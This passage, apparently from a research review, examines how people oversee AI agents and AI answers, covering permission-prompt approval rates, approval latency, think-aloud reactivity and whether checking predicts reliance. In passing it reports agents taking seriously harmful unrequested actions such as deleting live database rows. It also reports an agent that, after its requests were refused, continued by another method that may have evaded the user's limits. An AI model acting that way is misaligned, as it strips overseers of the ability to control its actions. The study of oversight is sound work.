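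Differences in expertise ought to have favoured Anthropic's testers. The post calls them "paid professional testers", and a chart caption quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) says "paid developers". Technical skill helps people understand a command only if they read it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others, perhaps because heavier users are more exposed to such problems and more used to the prompts. Yan's participants needed no technical skill, since anyone can judge whether they want an assistant reading their messages.

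Plain language probably helped them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of reports of agents damaging files, notes that prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In the game, players approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, although the log just above the prompt showed that the command would send data to an outside server.

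Better descriptions can improve people's judgement as well as make them more cautious. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, spelling out the consequences raised the detection rate by about 31 percentage points and the false alarm rate by about 6. These rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.3 for the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the fuller one, though each group had only 20 people. Most of the gain came from the extra information. A plain chronological log of the same facts brought the detection rate to 67.5%, and the further gain from organising those facts was statistically uncertain.

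However, wording is probably not the main reason for the testers' low score, because Anthropic chose commands that it considered clearly dangerous. Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer. They read raw commands under time pressure, but they knew to expect threats and saw them often.

The rarity of bad actions could account for much more of the gap, through the prevalence effect. A shift in threshold as large as the one in Wolfe and colleagues' simulated baggage screening would cut the 59.7% in Yan's study to about 24%. That would leave a much smaller difference to explain, though the calculation is rough because it borrows the shift from a different task. Within Yan's study, a higher share of bad actions did not make people stricter. Seven of the ten prompts were overreach for participants whose assistant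 had an AI reviewer, compared with seven of 18 for those who decided on everything, yet the first group approved slightly more of the overreach. Ten or 18 prompts may be too few for people to learn how common bad actions are.

The task may matter as much as rarity. Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and each prompt interrupted it. Yan told participants that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant", and participants in the game and in the study by Hossain and colleagues also did little except approve and refuse, so they had little other work to get back to.

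Before the simulated day, all of Yan's participants also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking, which gave them unintended practice. Five of the questions described unrequested actions much like those to come, including buying an optional pass, posting a public update and reading private messages. Of the seven overreach actions, only the airport call had no close counterpart among the questions, and nearly everyone approved it. It was also the most harmless of the seven, so the lack of practice may not be why they approved it. Still, the detection rate would probably be closer to that of Anthropic's testers in an experiment that left out the questions and gave participants other work to do.

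## Approval rates, approval latency and interruptions in deployed agents

Studies of everyday oversight depend on the records that agents keep, because nobody plants dangerous commands in ordinary use. The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%, but also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

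*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production and found that 15 ask users to approve actions while the agent is working.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic writes that the approval rate suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively". This is plausible, since testers in the experiment with planted commands refused only 13.6% of them. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless.

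Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A careful user refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. A careless user refuses 3% of all requests at random.

| User | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 198 | 97.1% |
| Careless | 3 | 297 | 97.0% |

The approval rates are almost identical, although the careful user catches 30 times as many harmful requests. An approval rate still sets an upper limit on the detection rate. For example, if 10% of requests were harmful, users who refused only 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones.

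The share of approval prompts that users ought to refuse is probably small, though Anthropic doesn't report it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible.

Automated reviewers also approve nearly everything, even though they don't get bored. OpenAI tested one on real requests from its Codex agent to act outside a restricted environment, and it approved 99.1%. OpenAI seems to have compared it with requests that users had approved, which could raise the figure. In March, Anthropic found that its automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but it also let through 17% of a set of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped.

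Some harmful actions get past manual approval. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Deleting rows from a live database counted as serious. Neither figure is a detection rate, because Anthropic did not count the harmful actions that users refused to approve.

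The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. Anthropic interprets it as a sign that users scrutinise plans more often than permission prompts. Plans may also give users more to disagree with. A plan sets out a whole approach, and a user who dislikes one step can reject the plan before the agent does the work. A permission prompt usually concerns a single step in work the user has already requested. If 40% of plans and 3% of commands need a change, users could reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands while checking both equally carefully.

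### Actions that never reach a prompt

Between March and August, the share of permission prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The mix of actions that reached a prompt also changed, because users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written such a rule, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands or had used a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

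These rules can raise or lower the approval rate even when the user's judgement stays the same. Suppose a user would refuse three of an agent's next 100 actions. If the agent asks about all of them, the approval rate is 97%. If a rule lets 80 harmless actions through without a prompt, the user sees the other 20 and refuses three, so the rate falls to 85%. If the rule instead lets the three unwanted actions through, the user approves every remaining prompt and the rate rises to 100%.

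Many real rules are broad enough to allow harmful commands. Anthropic warns that allowing any Python command is almost the same as allowing every command, since a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere.

### Whether experienced users move from approving to monitoring

In its February study, Anthropic compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. It measured how often they used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, and how often they interrupted the agent.

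| | Newer users | Experienced users | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) | Sessions |
| Interruptions | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% | Turns |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn takes about 45 seconds. A session can contain many turns, so per-turn and per-session rates are not directly comparable. If every turn had an independent 9% chance of interruption, 61% of ten-turn sessions would contain at least one interruption. With a 5% chance, 40% would.

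Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy, in which new users approve actions one by one and experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is to be expected, because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing a request and have to interrupt it instead.

For this to explain the whole increase, interruptions would have to be heavily concentrated in auto-approved sessions. Suppose users interrupt a share *a* of turns in auto-approved sessions and a share *m* in all other sessions. Suppose also that these shares don't change with experience, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Anthropic's approximate figures then give:

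0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5%

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%

The solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. Anthropic does not report the two rates separately, so its figures can't confirm that they differ this much. If they differ less, experienced users must also interrupt more often within at least one kind of session, for some other reason.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people learning to change the settings.

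Longer turns could raise the share of turns that users interrupt, even if users interrupted less often per minute of work. For example, a user who interrupts 5% of one-minute turns steps in once every 20 minutes of work, while a user who interrupts 9% of three-minute turns steps in about once every 33 minutes.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover only accounts created after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent this heavily may have preferred auto-approval from their first week. Following the same users over time would show whether individuals change.

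Even if users did interrupt agents more often, they would not necessarily be catching more errors. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

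People can also monitor an agent without interrupting it, or wait until it has finished before correcting it. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, measures supervision as the share of a turn during which the person is active, and classes 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision. A user who watched a whole turn without acting would presumably be classed the same way as one who was away. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users corrected the agent after a turn more often than they interrupted it.

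The evidence therefore fits a shift toward monitoring but doesn't establish one. The consequences of such a shift would also depend on the action. A user who notices an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and undo the edit. But a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react, so monitoring is a poor substitute for approval for such commands.

### What approval latency contains

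Approval latency is the time between a request for permission and the answer. It includes the time a person takes to notice the prompt, read it and decide what to do, as well as any time they spend away from the computer or busy with something else. A long latency is therefore not necessarily a better sign of care than the answer itself.

Suppose a prompt contains 60 words and the user reads 240 words a minute. Reading it takes 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25 minutes, or 15 seconds. The table gives four invented responses, with times in seconds.

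| What the user does | Noticing | Reading | Deciding | Being away | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the prompt and approves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Reads all of it and approves | 3 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Reads all of it, opens the file it names, then approves | 3 | 15 | 72 | 0 | 90 |
| Returns from a break, glances at it and approves | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88 | 90 |

A user who approves in two seconds can't have read the full prompt, because two seconds is enough to read only about eight words. They may still have had a good reason to approve, such as having checked the same command a minute earlier. A user who takes 90 seconds may have checked thoroughly or been away from the screen, so a long latency doesn't confirm a full reading.

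The number of words in a request is only a rough guide to how long a proper check should take. A request to run a script may be three words long, but checking it may mean reading the whole script.

Average approval latency can mislead because one long delay can dominate it. If a user approves 29 prompts in two seconds each and leaves the thirtieth unanswered for an hour, the average latency is about two minutes, while the median is two seconds. Researchers need the whole distribution, preferably with the length of each prompt.

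Anthropic's monitoring documentation describes an optional Claude Code log that records how long the agent waits for each permission decision and whether the request was accepted or rejected. An organisation can also choose to log the full command, so it could identify approvals that were too fast for anyone to have read the command. However, the log records each wait as a single duration, so it doesn't separate the time a person spent reading from the time they were away.

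No company or research group appears to have published a distribution of approval latencies for agents in everyday use. The closest recent figures are the decision times from Hossain and colleagues' simulated-agent experiment.

| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 45.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 56.7% |
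| Those details, the user's restriction and a chronological log | 38.6 seconds | 67.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 33.2 seconds | 75.8% |

When prompts gave more information, people generally took longer to decide and detected more. But people who saw the same facts organised around the consequences decided about five seconds faster and caught at least as much. A product team that used approval latency as a measure of care could therefore mistake the effect of a clearer prompt for a decline in checking.

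Over longer periods, approval latency can also be mostly waiting time. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed, the median time between an agent's submission and a person's review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, although they wrote fewer comments. The researchers attribute the increase to submissions waiting in a queue.

### How long people spent on browser security warnings

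Older research on web browsers offers better data on quick decisions in ordinary use. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings using automatic records from Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. One kind, the SSL warning, appeared when the browser could not verify a website's identity. The user could leave or continue to the site.

In Chrome, people continued past 70.2% of these warnings. Of those who continued, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, enough time to read about six words at 240 words a minute. Of those who left, 47% decided within 3.5 seconds. Akhawe and Felt conclude that people who continued often gave the warning less thought than those who left.

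People also continued faster past the more common types of warning. They made about half of their decisions to continue within 1.7 seconds when the site's certificate came from an unrecognised issuer, the most common problem. The equivalent times were 2.2 seconds when the certificate named a different site and 2.7 seconds when it had expired. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue from repeated warnings.

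Familiarity with the website could produce the same pattern. Chrome did not remember earlier decisions, so someone who visited the same misconfigured but harmless site every day saw the warning each time and could sensibly continue within a second without rereading it. Many SSL warnings were false alarms of this kind. The timing data don't separate first encounters from repeated ones.

Some people who continued past the warnings showed some thought. Firefox offered to remember the decision permanently, and people unticked that option 21.3% of the times they reached it. But people very rarely looked for more information, clicking "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

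The share of people who continued past SSL warnings also varied with the browser. Akhawe and Felt measured 70.2% in Chrome and about a third in Firefox, which required more clicks, remembered past decisions and worded its warning differently. Wang and colleagues give a higher figure, writing that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them.

These times probably include less time away from the screen than agent approval times would. A browser warning appears just after someone tries to open a page, when they are likely to be looking at the screen. An agent may ask for permission ten minutes into a task, after the user has started doing something else. Browser warnings also urged people to turn back, whereas an agent's prompt often concerns a routine step in work they asked for. The browser data show that people can make security decisions within two seconds, but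 can't be used to estimate how often agent users do so.

### Oversight outside the approval log

Some people who approve quickly may be relying on other safeguards. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they oversee agents and let them choose several answers.

| How they oversee the agent | Share | What an approval log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary | 69.2% | Nothing, unless it also records interruptions |
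| Check the result at the end | 52.3% | Nothing |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% | Possibly fewer prompts |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% | Possibly few prompts or fast approvals |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% | Possibly longer latencies |

One interviewee described limiting in advance which directories the agent could access and which commands it could use. Another let the agent run and checked the output at the end. In an approval log, either might look much like a third interviewee, who admitted to "just cross[ing] my fingers".

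A quick approval can also be reasonable when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can damage. Some interviewees paid less attention to prompts in a sandbox, and in the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A two-second approval in a sandbox carries less risk than the same approval on a company's live systems, but the two would look the same in a log of answers and times.

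These answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not check them against logs. The answers also varied with the question. 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

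An approval log can also make a refusal look more effective than it was. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued using a different method. The interviewee could not tell whether this method respected the limits they had meant to enforce. The log would record the refusals, but not whether the agent had found another way to do what the interviewee was trying to prevent.

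## How thinking aloud and being observed change checking

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they do a task. This might reveal why someone approved a command after two seconds, which an approval log can't show. The risk is reactivity, meaning that speaking, or knowing that someone is listening, may change how carefully people work.

In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked 44 people how thinking aloud had affected them. Each had just spent 30 minutes searching the web and taking notes on how gut bacteria influence health, while a moderator sat in the room and asked them to keep talking if they went quiet. The researchers sorted the written answers into 14 positive and seven negative effects, some of which could easily change how people check AI output.

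| Reported effect of thinking aloud | People who mentioned it (of 44) | What it could do to checking |
|---|---|---|
| Attention split between speaking and the task | 8 | Make people miss errors |
| Extra time | 7 | Lengthen dwell time without more scrutiny |
| More awareness of their own thinking | 6 | Make people notice doubts |
| Testing their own understanding | 5 | Add checks |
| More deliberate choices | 5 | Make people reconsider accepting an answer |
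| Self-consciousness about the observer | 3 | Make people take more care |

One participant described "taking the research more seriously so I didn't sound stupid." Five people found that speaking helped them concentrate, while three found that it distracted them.

These are self-reports, and the study had no silent group for comparison. Someone who felt slower may have worked at their usual speed. The question was open-ended and participants wrote whatever came to mind, so the counts don't estimate how many people experienced each effect. The task was web search, not checking AI output. The study is therefore most useful as a source of effects to test.

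### Three levels of verbalization

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) theorize that whether speaking changes thought depends on how much mental work a person must do to produce the words. They divide this work into three levels. The examples in the table apply the theory to checking.

| Level | What the person does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in mind | Reads a dose aloud from a chatbot's answer | None |
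| 2 | Puts an image or other non-verbal thought into words | Describes the dip in a chart that the AI summarised | Slower work, but the same steps |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Gives a reason for believing the answer | Possibly different steps and results |

Asking people to explain falls under level 3 because they often act without a reason in mind. They must then look for one, which brings in information they would not otherwise have considered. Asking them to mention only certain thoughts also counts, since they must check whether each thought qualifies. Asking participants to speak up whenever they notice an AI error would therefore be a level 3 instruction.

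Ericsson and Simon review several experiments that fit the theory. In one by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about as many problems, but the group that thought aloud took about 50% longer. In another, by Gagné and Smith, people who had to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, needed fewer moves. Wilder and Harvey later found the same benefit when people stated their reasons silently to themselves, which suggests that finding a reason mattered more than saying it aloud.

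Duncan told some people to think while they worked out the settings of a set of switches. They tried fewer settings than the others but took longer to find the solution. Ericsson and Simon suggest that these people had replaced some visible attempts with mental ones. If the same happened in a study of AI, people told to think carefully might open fewer sources or run fewer tests, and a log of visible actions would show less checking.

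The theory is also a reason to be cautious about Choi and Arguello's results. Ericsson and Simon argue that people who have to describe their thinking in general terms after a task may speculate, because they no longer remember the individual steps.

### Experiments with a silent comparison group

The largest body of evidence supports the theory. A meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) covered 94 studies, according to Double and Birney's review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019). *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) gives the meta-analysis's figures for two kinds of study. In 47 studies with 1,995 participants, people only voiced their thoughts, which made tasks take longer but had no other effect on performance. In 27 studies with 875 participants, people also gave explanations. Whether they did so accounted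 for an average of 24% of the variation in performance, and Double and Birney report that explaining generally improved it.

An average close to zero could still hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found both in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem and told those in the speaking condition to say what they were thinking without explaining it.

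| Task | Accuracy when speaking, compared with silence | Average time, silent | Average time, speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 points higher | 33.8 seconds | 41.2 seconds |
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | 14 points lower | 14.8 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| Solving anagrams | No significant change | 14.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Completing visual patterns (Raven's matrices) | No significant change | 35.8 seconds | 38.4 seconds |

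Across the four tasks together, accuracy did not differ significantly between thinking aloud and working silently. According to the theory, thinking aloud could interfere with the addition, which requires people to hold partial results in memory. But the theory predicted no change in accuracy for the gambles, and it gave more reason to expect a change for the visual patterns.

Russo and colleagues suggest that speaking may have made students more motivated to choose the right gamble. Each gamble offered a chance of winning a sum of money, such as a 54% chance of $4.30, and the sure way to find the better one was to multiply the two numbers for each. This is tedious, and a student could make a rough guess instead, but one who expects someone to hear the recording may do the multiplication. People checking an AI answer also choose between effort and a shortcut, so thinking aloud could make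 them check more. It could also make them worse at checking when the task strains memory, as when a programmer traces several variables through a function.

The experiment is too small to be conclusive. Each accuracy figure is based on 270 answers from only six students, so a few unusual students could have strongly affected it. The experiment still shows why researchers should not assume that the average result in the meta-analysis applies to their own task. Double and Birney describe another exception, in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points but did not help younger adults.

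Thinking aloud may also slow people's responses to interruptions. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes while small matching tasks interrupted them. Those who thought aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions than those who did not. Developers asked to think aloud while supervising a coding agent might therefore take longer to answer its permission requests than they would at work.

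### Asking people why they accepted an AI answer

Researchers already use think-aloud methods to study AI, with instructions at different levels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), four policy experts labelled the topics in interview transcripts, with suggestions from a language model, and voiced whatever came to mind. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), five people tested an AI fact-checking system and talked through their decisions. The script for the second study included a warning that the researcher might make a level 3 request by asking them "to explain a little more about why you did something."

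Suppose the system labels a claim false, and a participant is about to agree when the researcher asks why. The participant may already have a reason, but if not, they have to find one, so they reread the claim, look at the evidence and perhaps discover that the system is wrong. The recording then contains a successful check that the researcher's question caused. Waiting until after each decision to ask would solve only part of the problem, because the participant may prepare a reason before deciding on the next claim in case the researcher asks again.

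Postponing all questions until the end of the session has a different drawback. Russo and colleagues also tested reports that students gave immediately after each problem. When students had only their answers to remind them, they made 25% to 74% fewer statements than when they spoke during the task. Accuracy also changed for some of these students, even though they had worked in silence, perhaps because they knew they would have to report their thoughts.

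Some evidence suggests that examining people's reasons can change how much they rely on AI. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) tested a tool that looks for flaws in a person's argument for a decision and helps correct them. When people predicted house prices, the tool reduced overreliance more than ordinary AI support did, but it demanded more mental effort. The study doesn't show how a researcher asking "why?" would affect reliance, because the tool criticised people's arguments as well as drawing them out.

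No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to think aloud or work as usual while checking AI output. The closest evidence is correlational. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who voiced more of their thinking to an AI assistant did better on later work without it. But participants chose how much to say, so those who said more may already have been more thoughtful, and they were addressing an assistant rather than a researcher.

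*ThoughtTrace* (2026), which collected people's thoughts as they used language models, calls reactivity "fundamentally unavoidable" whenever people report what they are thinking. The meta-analysis suggests this is too pessimistic about how plain thinking aloud affects performance. But participants in *ThoughtTrace* gave reasons for their prompts and reactions to the model's answers, and the theory predicts that giving reasons changes behaviour. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) notes that large comparisons of people reasoning with and without speaking would still be useful.

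### When people refuse to be tracked

Software can record checking without requiring people to think aloud, but people may object to it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the address of every page they visited during the experiment. Most people abandoned the survey after the introduction, and the researchers attribute this to the extension. The 199 people in the final sample each answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them.

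Of these, 82 people (41%) visited at least one website other than an AI tool on every question, and 63 (32%) never did. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, 15% of participants always opened a source and 61% never did. The experiments differed in several ways; for example, Yazan and colleagues put a prominent "Web Search" button beside the chatbot. But the loss of participants alone could have produced a gap this large.

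Suppose 1,000 people start a survey, and 300 of them habitually check AI answers. If 30% of the checkers and 10% of the others agree to install the extension, 90 checkers and 70 others remain, and checkers make up 56% of the sample. If the percentages are reversed, 30 checkers and 210 others remain, and checkers make up 12.5%. Either could happen, because people who dislike effort may decline, but so may careful people who distrust unfamiliar software.

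Those who stayed knew that the extension was recording them. It showed them the addresses it had collected and let them remove any they did not want to share. This is good practice, but it also reminds people what the researchers are looking at. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have used a separate browser window to avoid tracking, in which case the log would be missing some of their checks.

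The researchers then excluded 32 of the 231 participants. One rule removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Another removed people who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and consulted neither the chatbot nor any other source. Such rules catch participants who aren't trying, but they can also remove the most overreliant users. If none of the 32 had visited an outside website, the share of participants who never visited one would have been 41% instead of 32%.

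Losing participants is less of a problem for the experiment's main comparison, between a warm chatbot and a neutral one. People who left after the introduction had not yet worked with either chatbot, so their leaving should have affected both groups similarly. The results may still not apply to the people who left.

### Compulsory review time

Researchers often make participants wait before they can continue, to stop them from clicking through. Yazan and colleagues locked the button to the next page for ten seconds. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) set the minimum wait at 20 seconds. Its 180 participants reviewed an AI assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two clarifying questions about their preferences. This group then spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each recommendation,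 compared with 80.7 seconds for the others.

A minimum viewing time raises the average and hides differences among the quickest people. If four people would naturally spend 5, 10, 60 and 120 seconds on a recommendation, their average is about 49 seconds. With a 20-second minimum, the average rises to 55 and the two quickest people both record 20 seconds. The extra seconds are also hard to interpret, because people may use them to read and find an error they would have missed, or may look away until the button unlocks.

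The 20-second minimum is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, because both averages were far above it. Participants who had answered clarifying questions were also faster on the next page, where they decided what to change and had no minimum (60.4 seconds compared with 81.0). But the experiment is a poor guide to how long people would look at such recommendations at home, where they could accept one after three seconds.

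### Instructions and questions that suggest an error

Zheng and colleagues told participants to evaluate each recommendation against the requirements of the scenario, but did not mention errors. Two of the three recommendations broke a requirement. For example, one proposed waiting two weeks for a lock that the user needed within one week. Participants who had not answered clarifying questions still accepted 39% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, and those who had answered them accepted 52%. Outside an experiment, nobody tells users to check the requirements, so they may well accept more. Every participant received the same instruction, so its effect is unknown.

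Instructions to judge accuracy, such as those that Irons and colleagues gave, are more direct, because they make checking the whole task.

Rating scales can also act as hints. After every question, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot, which implies that the chatbot might fail. If each reminder had made people more suspicious, they should have visited more websites as the experiment went on, but the researchers found no significant trend. However, the first reminder may have had the full effect, or tiredness may have offset growing suspicion. Participants did send the chatbot fewer messages on later questions.

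Even asking people how confident they are may change what they do. In Double and Birney's experiments, people solved Raven's matrices with or without rating their confidence after each one. Among older adults, rating their confidence improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of people who were not. Other experiments have found no effect, including one with general-knowledge questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking for ratings only at the end.

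### Displays that make looking costly

Hiding evidence behind clicks, as the Berlin researchers did, produces a log of what people look at but makes looking more work.

In a small pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, each of 21 people saw one recommendation that broke a requirement and another that misreported a source. Six people identified the broken requirement, but only one identified the factual error. The requirements were listed in the scenario, while in the main study's display the sources were behind a button. The extra click may have contributed to the gap, but the two kinds of error may also have differed in difficulty, so the pilot can't show how much the click mattered.

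Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes clearer evidence that the effort of checking affects overreliance. Crowdworkers solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Turn-by-turn written directions did not reduce overreliance, because checking them took as much work as solving the maze. Highlighting the AI's route on the maze reduced overreliance when the highlights clearly showed the route crossing a barrier, especially in the hardest mazes.

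Click logs can also omit the check that would reveal an error. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants opened at least one source for 46% of recommendations without clarifying questions and 37% with them. But the sources agreed with the faulty recommendations. To find the error, participants had to compare the recommendation with the list of requirements, which was always visible beside it without a click.

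### An experiment to measure the distortion

Researchers could measure several of these effects by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would think aloud and two would work as usual. Within each pair, one group would see a notice that the software records which sources they open, and the other would not. All four would use the same AI answers, with the same planted errors, for an ordinary task such as writing a travel plan. During the task, the researchers would not tell anyone to look for mistakes, make them wait or ask them to fill in a rating scale.

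Everyone, including people who will not see a notice, could consent at the start to a study that records how they use the page, without being told which actions matter. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the log and the planted errors and let anyone withdraw their data. Building the log into the page would avoid the need for an extension, so fewer people should leave before the experiment begins.

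The table gives invented detection rates to show how the comparison would work.

| | Working as usual | Thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|
| No notice about the log | 40% | 45% |
| Notice about the log | 46% | 60% |

In this example, thinking aloud alone adds 5 percentage points and the notice alone adds 6. Together they add 20, which is 9 more than the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who tested only the bottom-right group would overestimate ordinary detection by half. Researchers would also need the false alarm rate to tell whether people had only become more willing to reject answers.

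Suppose each person in such an experiment sees five planted errors, and someone who catches one is moderately more likely to catch the others (a correlation of 0.3). The experiment would then need about 340 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 10 points between speaking and working as usual, such as a change from 40% to 50% of errors caught. Showing that the two effects combine to add an extra 10 points would take about four times as many people.

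People who think aloud know that someone may hear them, so this design would not fully separate the effect of speaking from that of having an audience. A further group could work silently with a researcher in the room. An old Tower of Hanoi experiment by Davis and colleagues suggests that the observer's effect is worth testing. According to Ericsson and Simon, the experimenter's presence improved performance on a practice puzzle whether or not people had been told to give reasons for their moves.

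Researchers could ask another group to explain aloud why they accept each AI output they approve. If this group caught more errors than people who only voiced their thoughts, researchers would know that asking for a reason had prompted some of the checks they were trying to observe.

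## Whether checking effort predicts appropriate reliance

If people who check more also rely on AI more appropriately, an organisation could judge its reviewers from a log of their checks, without planting errors in the AI's output. To test this, researchers need to measure how much people checked, how many errors they caught and how much correct output they rejected. Few studies report all three. The table covers four that do, with the figure for the group that checked more listed first.

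| Study | How checking differed | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Opened a source, or did not | 37% / 24% | 18% / 25% | 0.6 / 0.0 |
| Irons and colleagues | 46 or 25 seconds per correct judgement | 74% / 40% | 9% / 2% | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 33 or 16 seconds per request | 76% / 45% | 14% / 8% | 1.8 / 1.3 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Opened links more often, or less often | 48% / 48% | 17% / 18% | 0.9 / 0.9 |

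The trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues was the only one in which participants who checked more both caught more errors and rejected less correct output. Those participants chose whether to click, so the ones who did may have been better judges anyway. In the next two experiments, the slower group caught more errors but also rejected more correct output, so some of the gain came from caution. The researchers also gave the two groups different evidence, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

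Villavicencio and colleagues found that checking and acceptance can change separately. Their diagram of uncertainty reduced checking but did not change acceptance. Shading uncertain words made no significant difference to clicks or searches, but people who saw the shading accepted 89% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% for people who saw no display of uncertainty.

Checking effort does not consistently predict appropriate reliance in the other cases either. In the Berlin experiments, operators who caught the false diagnosis in 2008 had checked far more than the others. Those who caught it in the first 2012 experiment had not, because many operators looked at the evidence without taking it in. Mammogram readers looked less intensively at both kinds of AI error, but did worse on one and better on the other.

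### Checking and the choice of job applicants

More intensive checking was associated with better decisions in an experiment by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), *Check the box!*. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants with help from a dashboard that rated each applicant's fit. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' pages. They scored a point for each of the five best-suited applicants they chose.

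Checking effort at this level correlated more strongly with the score than effort one level deeper, where the dashboard held transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with the applicants. Time, clicks and pages opened at this level had correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 with the score, compared with 0.12 to 0.23 for activity in the transcripts.

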